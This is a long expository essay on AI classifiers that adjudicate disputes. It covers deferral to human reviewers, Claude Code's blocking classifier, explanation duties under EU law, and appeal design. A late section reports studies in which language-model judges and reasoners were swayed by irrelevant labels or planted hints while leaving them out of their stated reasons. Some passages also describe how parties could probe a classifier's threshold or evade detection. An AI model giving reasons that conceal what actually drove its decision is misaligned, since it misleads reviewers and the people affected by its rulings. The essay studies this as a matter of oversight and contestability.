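The total is lowest when the classifier defers exactly the groups above the 10% threshold. Deferring 200 more disputes would lower the error rate, but the association would pay 10 per case to avoid an expected loss of 8. The table also shows that an operator could easily advertise a low error rate by deciding only easy cases, so the error rate of a classifier that can abstain means little without the share of cases it decided.

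Some methods come with a statistical guarantee. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model judges whether another model's answers are correct, and the operator chooses the highest acceptable risk of a wrong verdict. The method uses calibration cases labeled by people to set a limit on the judge's uncertainty that keeps the risk below the chosen level. When the judge is too uncertain about a new case, it searches the web for more evidence, and if that doesn't help, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

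The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as later cases. That assumption would fail if a new rule or a new kind of agent appeared, or if a rival shop designed its accusations to get past the classifier. The guarantee also assumes that the human labels are correct. That is reasonable for factual questions with known answers, but in disputes about an agent's motive the labels may be guesses.

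Even a valid guarantee is an average, so a classifier with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong on 30% of disputes about motive if such disputes were rare. The guarantee may also cover every case put to the classifier, including those it abstains on. If the classifier decides only half of those cases, a 5% bound allows up to 10% of its rulings to be wrong.

Gains from abstention don't always carry over to new data. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* studies language models that predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of something and compares the response. The method kept a prediction only when a panel of model judgments agreed on it by a wide enough margin. A test on fresh data, with the analysis fixed in advance, showed that the benefit could easily fail to transfer.

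### Sending cases to the people who can decide them

The cost rule uses one figure for the reviewer's chance of error, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Suppose the classifier has a 15% chance of error on each of two disputes. The first depends on ordinary delivery records, where reviewers err 3% of the time, so the threshold for deferring is 7% and the classifier should defer. The second depends on technical logs that confuse reviewers, who err 20% of the time, so the threshold is 24% and the classifier should decide the case.

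Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. The developer trains a router, which chooses whether the classifier or a reviewer decides each case, on examples that include both the reviewers' past decisions and the right answers. The router can then learn where reviewers do better than the classifier, not just where the classifier is unsure. This requires reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers, which a new institution won't have.

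The usual version of learning to defer assumes that a review has a fixed cost and happens at once. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) dropped that assumption, because reviewers are scarce and cases wait in a queue. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. In the cost rule, a queue raises *r*, the cost of a review, because every new case delays the others. If a long queue raised *r* from 4 to 12, the threshold in the example would go from 10% to 18%.

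Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng criticise this rule because the limits don't change with the reviewers' workload, and because a borderline average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A reviewer adds little if all posts of some type are about equally, and mildly, harmless, but a type that looks harmless on average may contain a few very harmful posts that only a person would recognise.

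Lykouris and Weng's algorithm makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post as it arrives, then estimates the loss that decision would cause over the post's lifetime without review. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that loss is greater than the loss from delaying the review of other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Lykouris and Weng compared the algorithm's losses with those of an ideal policy that has the same number of reviewers. They proved that the gap grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay in circulation. With software alone or people alone, the gap can grow in direct proportion to that time.

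Their model assumes that a reviewer always sees the truth, so *h* is zero, but it does capture a problem that any deferring classifier has. Only deferred cases get a human label, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about some kind of case never gets the labels that would correct it. Lykouris and Weng therefore give a second version of the algorithm that sends some posts to reviewers mainly to get labels. It keeps at most one such post waiting at once, to protect the reviewers' time.

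### Missing evidence and missing rules

A classifier may be unsure because it lacks evidence or because the rule doesn't settle the case. In the shop owner's dispute, the missing evidence is the delivery records. Suppose instead that the records are complete, and the agent had already planned to drop the supplier but did so a month early because of the official's message. More documents wouldn't help, because it's unclear whether the rule against yielding to political pressure covers a change only in the timing of a decision.

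Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, built this distinction into a content moderation system. Their language models had to answer with one of four codes: no, yes, inconclusive for lack of evidence, or inconclusive because the definition doesn't settle the case. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases that expose a gap in the rule prompt the people who wrote it to revise it.

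But a senior reviewer with the same incomplete file may do no better than the classifier. It makes more sense to get the missing evidence before deferring, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses web search for this purpose. In the shop's case, no web search would find the delivery records, so the association would have to ask the trader for them.

Classifiers may also confuse the two kinds of gap. *EARS* (2026) studies agents that decline requests they can't handle. It found ready-made model judges unreliable at telling categories of abstention apart, because the differences are subtle and depend on the rules of the task. The remedy was to test the judge on examples labelled by people, use a second model to analyse the judge's mistakes, and revise the judge's instructions.

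#### Predicting when the model is wrong

Bachar and colleagues did not simply defer the cases on which a model abstained, which were fewer than 5% of the data. They trained a second, much simpler statistical model to predict whether the language model's answer was correct. Where a language model had abstained, they forced it to answer yes or no so that they could check the answer, but kept the abstention as a clue. The predictor used three groups of features:

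- **Answer probabilities.** These include the probability of the likeliest answer, its lead over the runner-up and how widely the probability is spread over the top five.
- **Stated confidence.** The language model gave a number from 0 to 100 and a band from very low to very high.
- **Abstention codes.** Two flags recorded whether the model had reported missing evidence or a gap in the definition.

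The system trusted an answer if its predicted chance of being correct reached a threshold, and otherwise escalated the case to a person. Bachar and colleagues used separate data to choose the threshold that minimised cost. In the notation above, each wrong answer trusted costs *c*, each correct answer escalated costs *r*, and each wrong answer escalated costs *r* − *c*. They estimated *r* from reviewers' time and pay, and *c* from the customers a company would lose through undetected errors. By these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an error.

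They tested nine language models on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violence and conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. The test sets had roughly 900 text cases with 135 errors and 300 videos with 45 errors. The table compares the predictor with the lowest-cost of three simpler methods, each based on a single measure of the answer probabilities. Each entry gives the cost, with the number of escalations in brackets.

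| Language model | Text: best single measure | Text: predictor | Video: best single measure | Video: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $132 (331) | $38 (148) | $37 (107) | $22 (80) |
| GPT-4o | $74 (275) | $51 (151) | $40 (72) | $29 (38) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $69 (258) | $45 (212) | $32 (85) | $30 (40) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $122 (315) | $77 (227) | $51 (90) | $40 (20) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $74 (248) | $41 (162) | $80 (162) | $45 (64) |
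| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $97 (297) | $69 (238) | $35 (7) | $34 (15) |
| Qwen3-14B | $98 (84) | $56 (205) | $36 (17) | $36 (65) |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | $47 (35) | $47 (46) |
| Llama 3.2-11B | not tested | not tested | $38 (33) | $39 (78) |

On text, the predictor helped every model. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the cost from $132 to $38 and the number of escalations from 331 to 148. On video, the results were mixed. The predictor saved nothing with Llama or either Qwen model, and it saved only a dollar or two with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is too little to mean much with 45 errors in the test. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, using the predictor on video cost more than the $42 it would have cost to trust every answer and escalate nothing.

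The dollar figures overstate the benefit of escalation because the formula counts each caught error twice. Escalating a wrong answer avoids the charge *c* for trusting it, and the formula then subtracts *c* as well. A well-calibrated system using this formula would escalate any answer with more than a 32% chance of error, whereas the ordinary cost rule with a perfect reviewer would set the threshold at 64%.

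Counting each error once changes the result considerably. The published figures for GPT-4o-mini on text imply that about 95 of the 148 escalated answers, or 64%, were wrong. Each review costs 64% as much as an error, so the reviews save only as much as they cost, and the total is about $127, the same as for trusting every answer. The predictor is still much better than the best single measure, for which the total would be about $229 because only about 31% of the answers it escalated were wrong.

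The price ratio also matters. An association that counted the harm to a sole trader would have a much larger *c*, and escalation would be well worth its cost. An extended version of the study recalculates the costs for other price ratios, but its figures don't follow from the formula. For GPT-4o-mini on text, Bachar and colleagues give a relative cost of 78 when a review costs 40% as much as an error, 38 at 64% and 178 at 90%. With the same cases escalated, more expensive reviews could only raise the cost, so it should not fall from 78 to 38.

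Removing any of the three groups of features made the system worse, and removing the answer probabilities usually had the largest effect. Bachar and colleagues also had the language models write out their reasoning before answering. This raised the models' confidence without improving calibration, so the results in the table come from direct answers. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and later models might behave differently.

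### Tests on models from 2026

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested nine more recent models along with GPT-4o-mini. Each model was asked to read a passage from an American court opinion and choose which of several holdings (legal points decided in earlier cases) the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". These items resemble disputes in which the decisive document is missing.

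Most models still chose a holding when none was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 38% of these items, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and GPT-4o-mini, the worst, in 86%. This shows some progress, but not enough to rely on these models to detect that the correct holding is missing. When there was a correct holding, all of them wrongly answered "none" in fewer than 8% of items.

Four of the ten were decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct one, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that had one. Operators can set how probable "none" must be before such a model abstains. Even with this adjustment, decision models did not outperform every ordinary model. With its threshold set so that it wrongly abstained as often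 as Gemini, the decision model pplx-decider recognised 58% of the items without a correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62%.

Using two models together worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The arrangement is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, and few people would consider a wrongful ruling less harmful than that. It works because the two models often make different mistakes, which is less likely if they are closely related.

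Demir used mostly small, cheap models and set the ordinary ones to do little or no reasoning, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. But more reasoning may not help. Demir cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. This is consistent with what Bachar and colleagues found when their models wrote out their reasoning.

### What happens while a case waits

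Deferring a case takes time, and someone has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. If the case concerns a planned action, the agent can go ahead, wait, or take a step it can undo later, such as reserving goods without paying for them. If the agent has already acted, someone has to decide how other parties treat it until a reviewer rules on the case.

The shop's agent had already dropped the supplier, so a pause would mean suspending the shop's other trade. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent broke the rule. Suspension would cost an innocent trader 50 a day, and letting a guilty one continue would cause 20 a day of harm. Suspending the shop has an expected cost of 70% × 50 = 35 a day, and letting it trade has an expected cost of 30% × 20 = 6. The association might do better still with a reversible measure, such as asking the trader to keep the supplier's account open and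 sign no long contract with a replacement. If that cost the trader 2 a day and prevented three quarters of the harm, the expected cost would be 2 + 30% × 5 = 3.5 a day.

The association would also have to be careful about what it published. If it marked the case "under review" in a register that other agents consult, some might refuse to deal with the shop to be safe, and the trader would face a boycott without any ruling. The Uber decision suggests that an automatic temporary suspension can itself be a significant decision under EU law.

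Claude Code does the opposite and stops the action by default. Its classifier either allows an action or blocks it, with no separate code for doubt, so a person becomes involved only after a refusal. After a block, the agent receives a reason and continues the task, usually by a safer route. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, and the agent may then try again, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

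After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user to approve or reject the action. Approving it restarts auto mode. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

Not every refusal reaches a person. If the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action without notifying the user or adding it to the list. In an unattended run with no way to ask anybody, the agent keeps working after it reaches the limit, and the blocked action simply doesn't happen. (Anthropic's earlier engineering post described such a run as ending at that point.)

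Stopping by default suits programming, where a wrongful block usually means one more attempt. It would suit the shop much less. If an association's classifier failed to return a ruling and every counterparty treated that as a refusal, a technical fault would leave the shop with nothing to sell.

### Signs of too much caution and too much confidence

To check whether the classifier defers too often, the operator can record the label it would have given if forced to choose, hide that label from the reviewer, and compare it with the reviewer's own. With the costs used above, deferral is worthwhile only when the classifier has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If reviewers independently reach the classifier's label in 97 of 100 deferred cases, the classifier is deferring too often.

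A high rate of agreement is harder to interpret when reviewers can see what they are agreeing with. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, which could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that users have stopped reading them. Anthropic suspects that both are partly true, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users do push back when a question seems worth their attention, which suggests that the system requests permission too often.

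Excessive confidence is harder to see, because nobody routinely checks the cases that the classifier decides. Complaints reveal some wrongful rulings, but when the classifier misses a violation, there may be no one who knows enough to complain. The operator therefore has to send a random sample of decided cases to reviewers. If the classifier's predicted error rate averages 5%, about 10 cases in a sample of 200 should be wrong, and 20 would be very unlikely by chance.

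The operator can also copy Demir's method and remove the decisive evidence. The association could take disputes it has already settled, delete the delivery records and submit them again. A classifier that still rules with confidence is relying on the official's message and the timing alone. The test also needs complete files, because a classifier that abstains on everything would pass on the incomplete ones. Before any extra training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose a wrong holding in only 22% of Demir's items that had no correct holding, fewer than any of the ten main models. But it also answered "none" in 58% of the items that did have one.

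## Telling the affected party what was decided and why

If the classifier does rule against the shop's agent, the trader needs to know enough about the ruling to find a mistake in it. The association could send this:

> Your purchasing agent has breached our standards on supplier relations, and we now list it as non-compliant. We based this decision on communications and transaction data.

The trader can't tell which order or which message the ruling concerns, so the trader can say little in reply except that the agent did nothing wrong. Thornhill's comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, gives a parallel from hiring. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the records and ask whether the employer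 left out a job.

### A notice the trader can use

A usable notice identifies the conduct, the rule and its version, the facts and their sources, how the rule applies to those facts, the model's part in the decision, the consequences, and how to appeal. For the shop, it might read:

> On 3 March at 16:40, your agent cancelled its standing order with this supplier. Under rule 7, version 3, in force since 1 January, an agent may not drop a supplier because a public official asks it to. At 10:15 on 3 March, an official's message urged your agent to stop buying from the supplier. Another member gave us a copy of the message, and the time of the cancellation comes from the order system. We had no delivery records and no earlier complaints about the supplier. Version 2.1 of our classifier, a language model, ruled that the message caused the cancellation, because the cancellation came about six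 hours later and nothing on file pointed to a business reason. No person reviewed the ruling. Members can see it from 5 March and may refuse to deal with your agent. We have not found that you took money or failed to pay anyone. Until 4 April, you can ask our appeals office to decide the case again. Records from before the message that show a business reason could change the result.

Each part makes a different objection possible:

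| Part of the notice | An objection the trader could now make |
|---|---|
| Conduct | The agent cancelled that order the day before the message arrived. |
| Rule | Version 3 was not yet in force. |
| Facts and sources | The copy leaves out the agent's reply, in which it refused. |
| Application | The supplier had delivered late for months, which explains the cancellation. |
| Who decided | Article 22 required a person to take this decision. |
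| Consequences | Exclusion by every member is too heavy a response to one cancelled order. |
| Appeal | The notice arrived after the deadline. |

A shrewd trader might guess some of this from the poor notice. But the most useful sentence in the good notice is the association's admission that it had no delivery records, because the trader then knows what evidence to send.

The version numbers matter because a rule or a model can change between the conduct and the appeal. An updated classifier may label the same file differently under the same rule, and nobody can reproduce the original ruling without knowing which model made it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American government agencies document the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use. It would also require a new procedure before any change to a model that amounts to amending the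 rule the model applies.

The sentence about money and payment keeps people from reading more into a status label than the decision-maker established, a tendency Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency*. A counterparty who sees "non-compliant" may assume that the trader took a bribe. Brandes therefore wants decision records to state what a status does not establish, what conditions it depends on, and whether someone else could reproduce it from the same material.

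### Justifications, causes and counterfactuals

People use the word "explanation" for several things. A justification applies the rule to the facts, as the "application" part of the notice does. A causal account describes what made the model produce its output, for example that the word "election" in the official's message made the label "forbidden" more likely. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result, such as adding complaints about late deliveries to the file.

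An appeal needs the justification because whoever decides the appeal must judge whether the agent broke the rule. The trader can dispute each step of a justification by denying a fact, offering another reading of the rule or supplying a better reason for the cancellation. A causal account may be true but give the trader nothing to dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the point that an accurate account of which factors mattered is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues similarly that the law on credit scoring calls for a justification of the decision, which an explanation of the model does not supply.

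American credit law also requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. In 2022–23 the federal consumer finance regulator said in guidance that a lender can't escape this duty by saying its model is too complex. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty is still in the statute.

A causal account matters when the complaint is about the classifier, for instance that it treats small shops more harshly than chains. A trader can rarely show that from one ruling, so the account is more useful to someone who can examine many.

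A counterfactual helps an appellant only if it identifies a change they can make on appeal, such as adding evidence. A trader who is told "Your agent would have passed if the file had contained complaints about late deliveries" can win by submitting such complaints, if they have them. "Your agent would have passed if it had waited two weeks" is advice for next time and presupposes that the ruling was correct.

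### What explanation methods can prove

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether three standard methods for explaining a model's output can show that a decision was wrong. The counterfactual method finds a very similar case with the opposite result. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around the case to show whether each factor raises or lowers the result. Anchors looks for a set of conditions that almost always produces the same result in similar cases.

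They proved that even when an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition about how the model should behave, it shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case. Suppose the classifier forbids the cancellation at a gap of six hours but would have permitted it at seven. If an hour should make no difference, one of those labels is wrong, but it may well be the seven-hour one, which would not help the trader. The proofs concern models that work from a fixed list of measured features, but this reasoning applies equally to a language model that reads a file.

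Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

- **Incorrect facts.** The classifier relied on a wrong time for the message, and the correct time would have changed the label.
- **Overlooked evidence.** The delivery records show a reason that the classifier never considered.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Another model, built in the same way and just as accurate, would have permitted the cancellation.

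If 7 of 10 equally good models would label the conduct as forbidden and 3 as permitted, a model picked at random has an estimated chance of at least 30% of being wrong, whichever label is right. That is the chance before anyone sees the result, so it does not mean that the adverse ruling has a 30% chance of being wrong. But the disagreement does show that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a fair reason to have a person look at the case.

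Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals. In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, or if he were white. The counterfactual about race is a reason to demand a new decision, because race should not have mattered. Similarly, the trader would have a serious complaint if the classifier would have permitted the cancellation had the official belonged to another party.

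These views conflict less than they seem to, because they set different standards. Huang and Grote ask whether the information is enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept the decision-maker's own norms and consider only mistakes in applying them.

But an operator that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can mention Kenji's experience and leave out his race. Disclosing all of them is impractical. Ten characteristics that should not matter, each with two possible values, give 1,023 combinations of changes to test. Testing the characteristics one at a time could miss discrimination that appears only when two of them change together.

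### What Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose

EU law on explanations now rests largely on the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score and other information it sent suggested that CK's credit was very good.

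An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. CK had to be able to understand which personal data the company had used in the decision. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex, and if the real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain how it reached the real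 one.

The Court tied this right to the right to contest, reasoning that people cannot properly challenge a decision until they understand the reasons for it. It added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, this kind of counterfactual explanation might leave CK unable to show that the refusal was wrong. But CK also had a separate right to see and check the personal data, and an incorrect fact can justify a reversal.

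Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed case by case.

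If the GDPR applies, the retailers' association could therefore not refuse to explain a ruling at all by calling its classifier proprietary. In one respect, explaining would be easier for it than for Dun & Bradstreet, because its classifier works from a written policy and a case file that the trader can read. Disclosing billions of model parameters would not help the trader understand the ruling. People exercise this right by asking for an explanation, but a trader facing a boycott has little time for correspondence, so it makes sense to send the explanation with the ruling.

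### Statements of reasons on online platforms

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a notice without anyone having to ask. It applies to hosting services, which store what their users provide. When such a service removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement must contain:

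- the restriction, with its duration and territory where relevant
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- the ways to seek redress

The statement is due by the time the restriction begins. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must reasonably allow the user to seek redress effectively. These requirements cover most of what the good notice contains, but not the version of the rule. Article 17 would probably not protect the shop, because a cancelled order is not content on a hosting service. The association could still copy the article's list.

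Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Researchers have mostly been disappointed by what they found there, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews their work. By one estimate, over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms, not a law. Another study found that nearly half of the platforms it analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Ranucci and colleagues note that there is no benchmark for how precise a statement must be, so each platform decides how much detail is reasonable.

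Some statements also appear to be wrong about whether a person or an automated system made the decision. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but declared no fully automated actions in the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes similar inconsistencies on social media, where platforms met the formal requirements but left out many informative optional details.

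Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, or in 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The only statement that passed the stricter reading was about a browser extension. The platform had removed it for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use, a claim its developer could check in minutes.

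Because the sample is so small, the share of platforms whose statements lack such an explanation could be anywhere from about half to 86%. A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it. The public entries may also contain less detail than the statements users received. For example, the database has no field for redress, although the statement sent to the user must include it. Even so, the results suggest that requiring platforms to fill in a field for reasons does not ensure that they give useful reasons.

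### Whether a model's reasons reflect what drove its answer

A language model can easily give a specific and fluent reason for a label, but that reason may have had little to do with how it chose the label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for when a model acting as a judge gives reasons that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a ruling. Six models each chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers attached an irrelevant label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing.

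On creative writing, models chose the first text 9 to 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled as the newer one than when the dates were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift but never mentioned the dates in its reasons, and no model mentioned them in more than 5% of cases. On factual answers, two models often mentioned the dates, Gemma 3 in 46% of cases and Qwen3 in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

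GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual answers and never mentioned the dates, so its stated reasons must have been incomplete in many cases. The smallest shifts could be chance, and where a swap did not change the choice, an explanation that left out the date may have been accurate.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may be more revealing than the answer itself. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint:

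| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A person who saw only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about 67% of these cases. The share in which only the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Keyword searches are crude. A long reasoning text may contain "source" or "pattern" for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate the gap between reasoning and answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study of the same data, used a language model to judge whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint. It found that 69.7% of the reasoning texts did, compared with about 88% by keyword. Some models may also have made the same mistake without the hint. Neither problem explains a case like GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged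 the hint in 84.9% of its reasoning texts by the stricter measure, while none of its 819 answers contained a related keyword.

These experiments used exam questions and writing samples, and newer models may disclose more of what influences their answers. The results are still good reason for the association to keep the classifier's full reasoning for a reviewer, but not to treat even that as a complete record. The association can also test for hidden influences directly by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the official's party or the spelling in the trader's messages, and running the shop's case again. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a more systematic version of this test on hiring, loan and university admission decisions to look for factors that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared in its stated reasons.

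### Judging a ruling on its stated reasons

A defender of the classifier could reply that if the facts in the notice are true and show that the agent broke the rule, the ruling is correct whatever happened inside the model. Similarly, a court's sound judgment would stand even if the judge had been in a bad mood.

One of Brandes's invented examples supports this reply. In it, an automated system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began, although this change was made before the study started. The record was honest and complete, so a reader could apply the rule to the listed dates and find the mistake without knowing how the system worked internally.

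The reply is weaker when the facts don't settle the case. A gap of six hours is evidence that the agent yielded to pressure, but not proof. Suppose 100 shops have equally ambiguous files, and the classifier rules against 40 of the 50 whose owners write poor English but only 10 of the other 50. All 50 adverse notices could cite the timing, and each would look reasonable by itself, so the bias would show only when someone compared the rulings.

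A trader who disproves the stated reason may also have to start over. Suppose the delivery records explain the cancellation, and the association runs the classifier again. If something else drove the label, the classifier may return the same label with a new reason.

Brandes describes how American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds, but it may not add new ones. The association could bind itself in the same way, so that a ruling is overturned if its stated reasons fail, and any new reason requires a new ruling and a new notice. The stated reasons would then decide the trader's appeal even if they had not caused the original label. Bias across many rulings would still need separate testing.

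EU law may require the association to take some account of what caused the model's decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so a plausible justification that the model wrote afterwards might not qualify. The Court has not yet ruled on reasons written by a language model.

### Reasons that teach evasion

A detailed notice also informs dishonest traders. If a trader who wants to please the official learns that a gap of six hours counted against the shop's agent, that trader can tell an agent to wait two weeks.

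How much a notice helps guilty traders depends on what it reveals. They already know what the agent did. The rule should also be readable, because people can't follow it otherwise. Article 14 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires online services to publish their restrictions on content, including information about algorithmic decisions and human review. The method of detection is more sensitive. The association can disclose that the cancellation came six hours after the message without revealing that it searches for every gap shorter than ten days.

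Some of the resulting changes in behaviour are welcome. If agents learn to record a business reason before they drop a supplier, many will have a real one. Others will invent one, but a false claim of late deliveries can be checked against the supplier's own records.

Article 17 does not require reasons for removing deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, such as spam. A spammer can send thousands of variations, learn from each refusal and lose almost nothing when one fails. The case for withholding reasons from a trader with one shop is much weaker, because the trader gets few attempts and could lose the business on the first.

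The association can limit what it discloses without sending an empty notice:

- **Separate public and private versions.** The register could show only the label, the rule and what the ruling does not establish, while the trader receives the facts. This would also keep disputed claims about late deliveries from damaging the supplier.
- **Protection for informants.** Article 17 requires a service to name the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary. If a rival reported the shop, the trader has a reason to want the name, since the rival may have altered the message. A reviewer could check this without revealing it.
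- **Confidential disclosure.** As in the Dun & Bradstreet case, an independent body could see the sensitive material and decide how much to pass on. The drawback is that the trader can't answer evidence that only the reviewer has seen.
- **A limited number of questions.** Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a fixed number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues would similarly let them try a limited set of relevant inputs.

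A trader could work out the classifier's threshold even with a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the classifier permits a cancellation once the gap reaches some number of days between 1 and 64. By asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, the trader could find the exact number in six questions. It would be safer to let the trader test only documented corrections, such as the real delivery dates.

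## Designing the appeal

The trader has received a notice and has a month to appeal, while a growing number of businesses refuse to sell to the shop. What an appeal can achieve depends on choices the association made before the dispute: which objections it hears, who decides them and how fast, who has to prove what, and whether the ruling stays in force during the appeal.

### Grounds

The trader could object that the facts are wrong, that the classifier misapplied the rule, that the rule doesn't cover the case, or that the rule itself is bad.

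| Ground | What the trader might argue | What a successful appeal should change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The agent cancelled because the supplier had delivered late for months. | This ruling |
| Misread rule | Rule 7 forbids cancelling because an official asked, and the classifier treated cancelling soon afterwards as enough. | This ruling and any others that rest on the same reading |
| Rule doesn't apply | The agent cancelled one standing order but kept buying other goods, so it never dropped the supplier. | This ruling, and perhaps the wording of the rule |
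| Bad rule | Rule 7 would also punish an agent for heeding an official's warning about contaminated stock. | The rule, for everyone |

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) draws a broader distinction between disputes about facts and disputes about norms. A person refused a loan may say that the bank has the wrong figure for their debts, or that fair lending should override the bank's debt limit. The applicant can settle the first dispute with documents, but the second needs a person or body with the authority to decide what the rule means.

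Complaints that a rule is bad are hard for an appeals office to handle. If every reviewer could set aside rules they disliked, nobody could predict the labels, and Hadfield and Weingast's buyers would lose their reason to follow the labels. But an association that refuses to hear such complaints may never learn that rule 7 catches honest warnings about food safety. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests a separate petition for changing a rule, which the rule-makers would have to answer. The appeals office could then decide the trader's case under the existing rule and forward the complaint to the rule-makers.

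### Who decides the appeal

The cheapest option is to run the same model again. If the file hasn't changed, a rerun shows only how stable the label is. If the classifier labels the conduct "forbidden" in six runs out of ten, the ruling was close to a coin toss and a person should look at it. Getting the same label ten times out of ten is weak evidence that the ruling is correct, because a model that misreads rule 7 will probably misread it every time. A rerun is more useful when the trader has added the delivery records. The association should still limit the number of attempts, because if a guilty trader's file has a 10% chance of passing on each independent run, seven runs give it a 52% chance of passing at least once.

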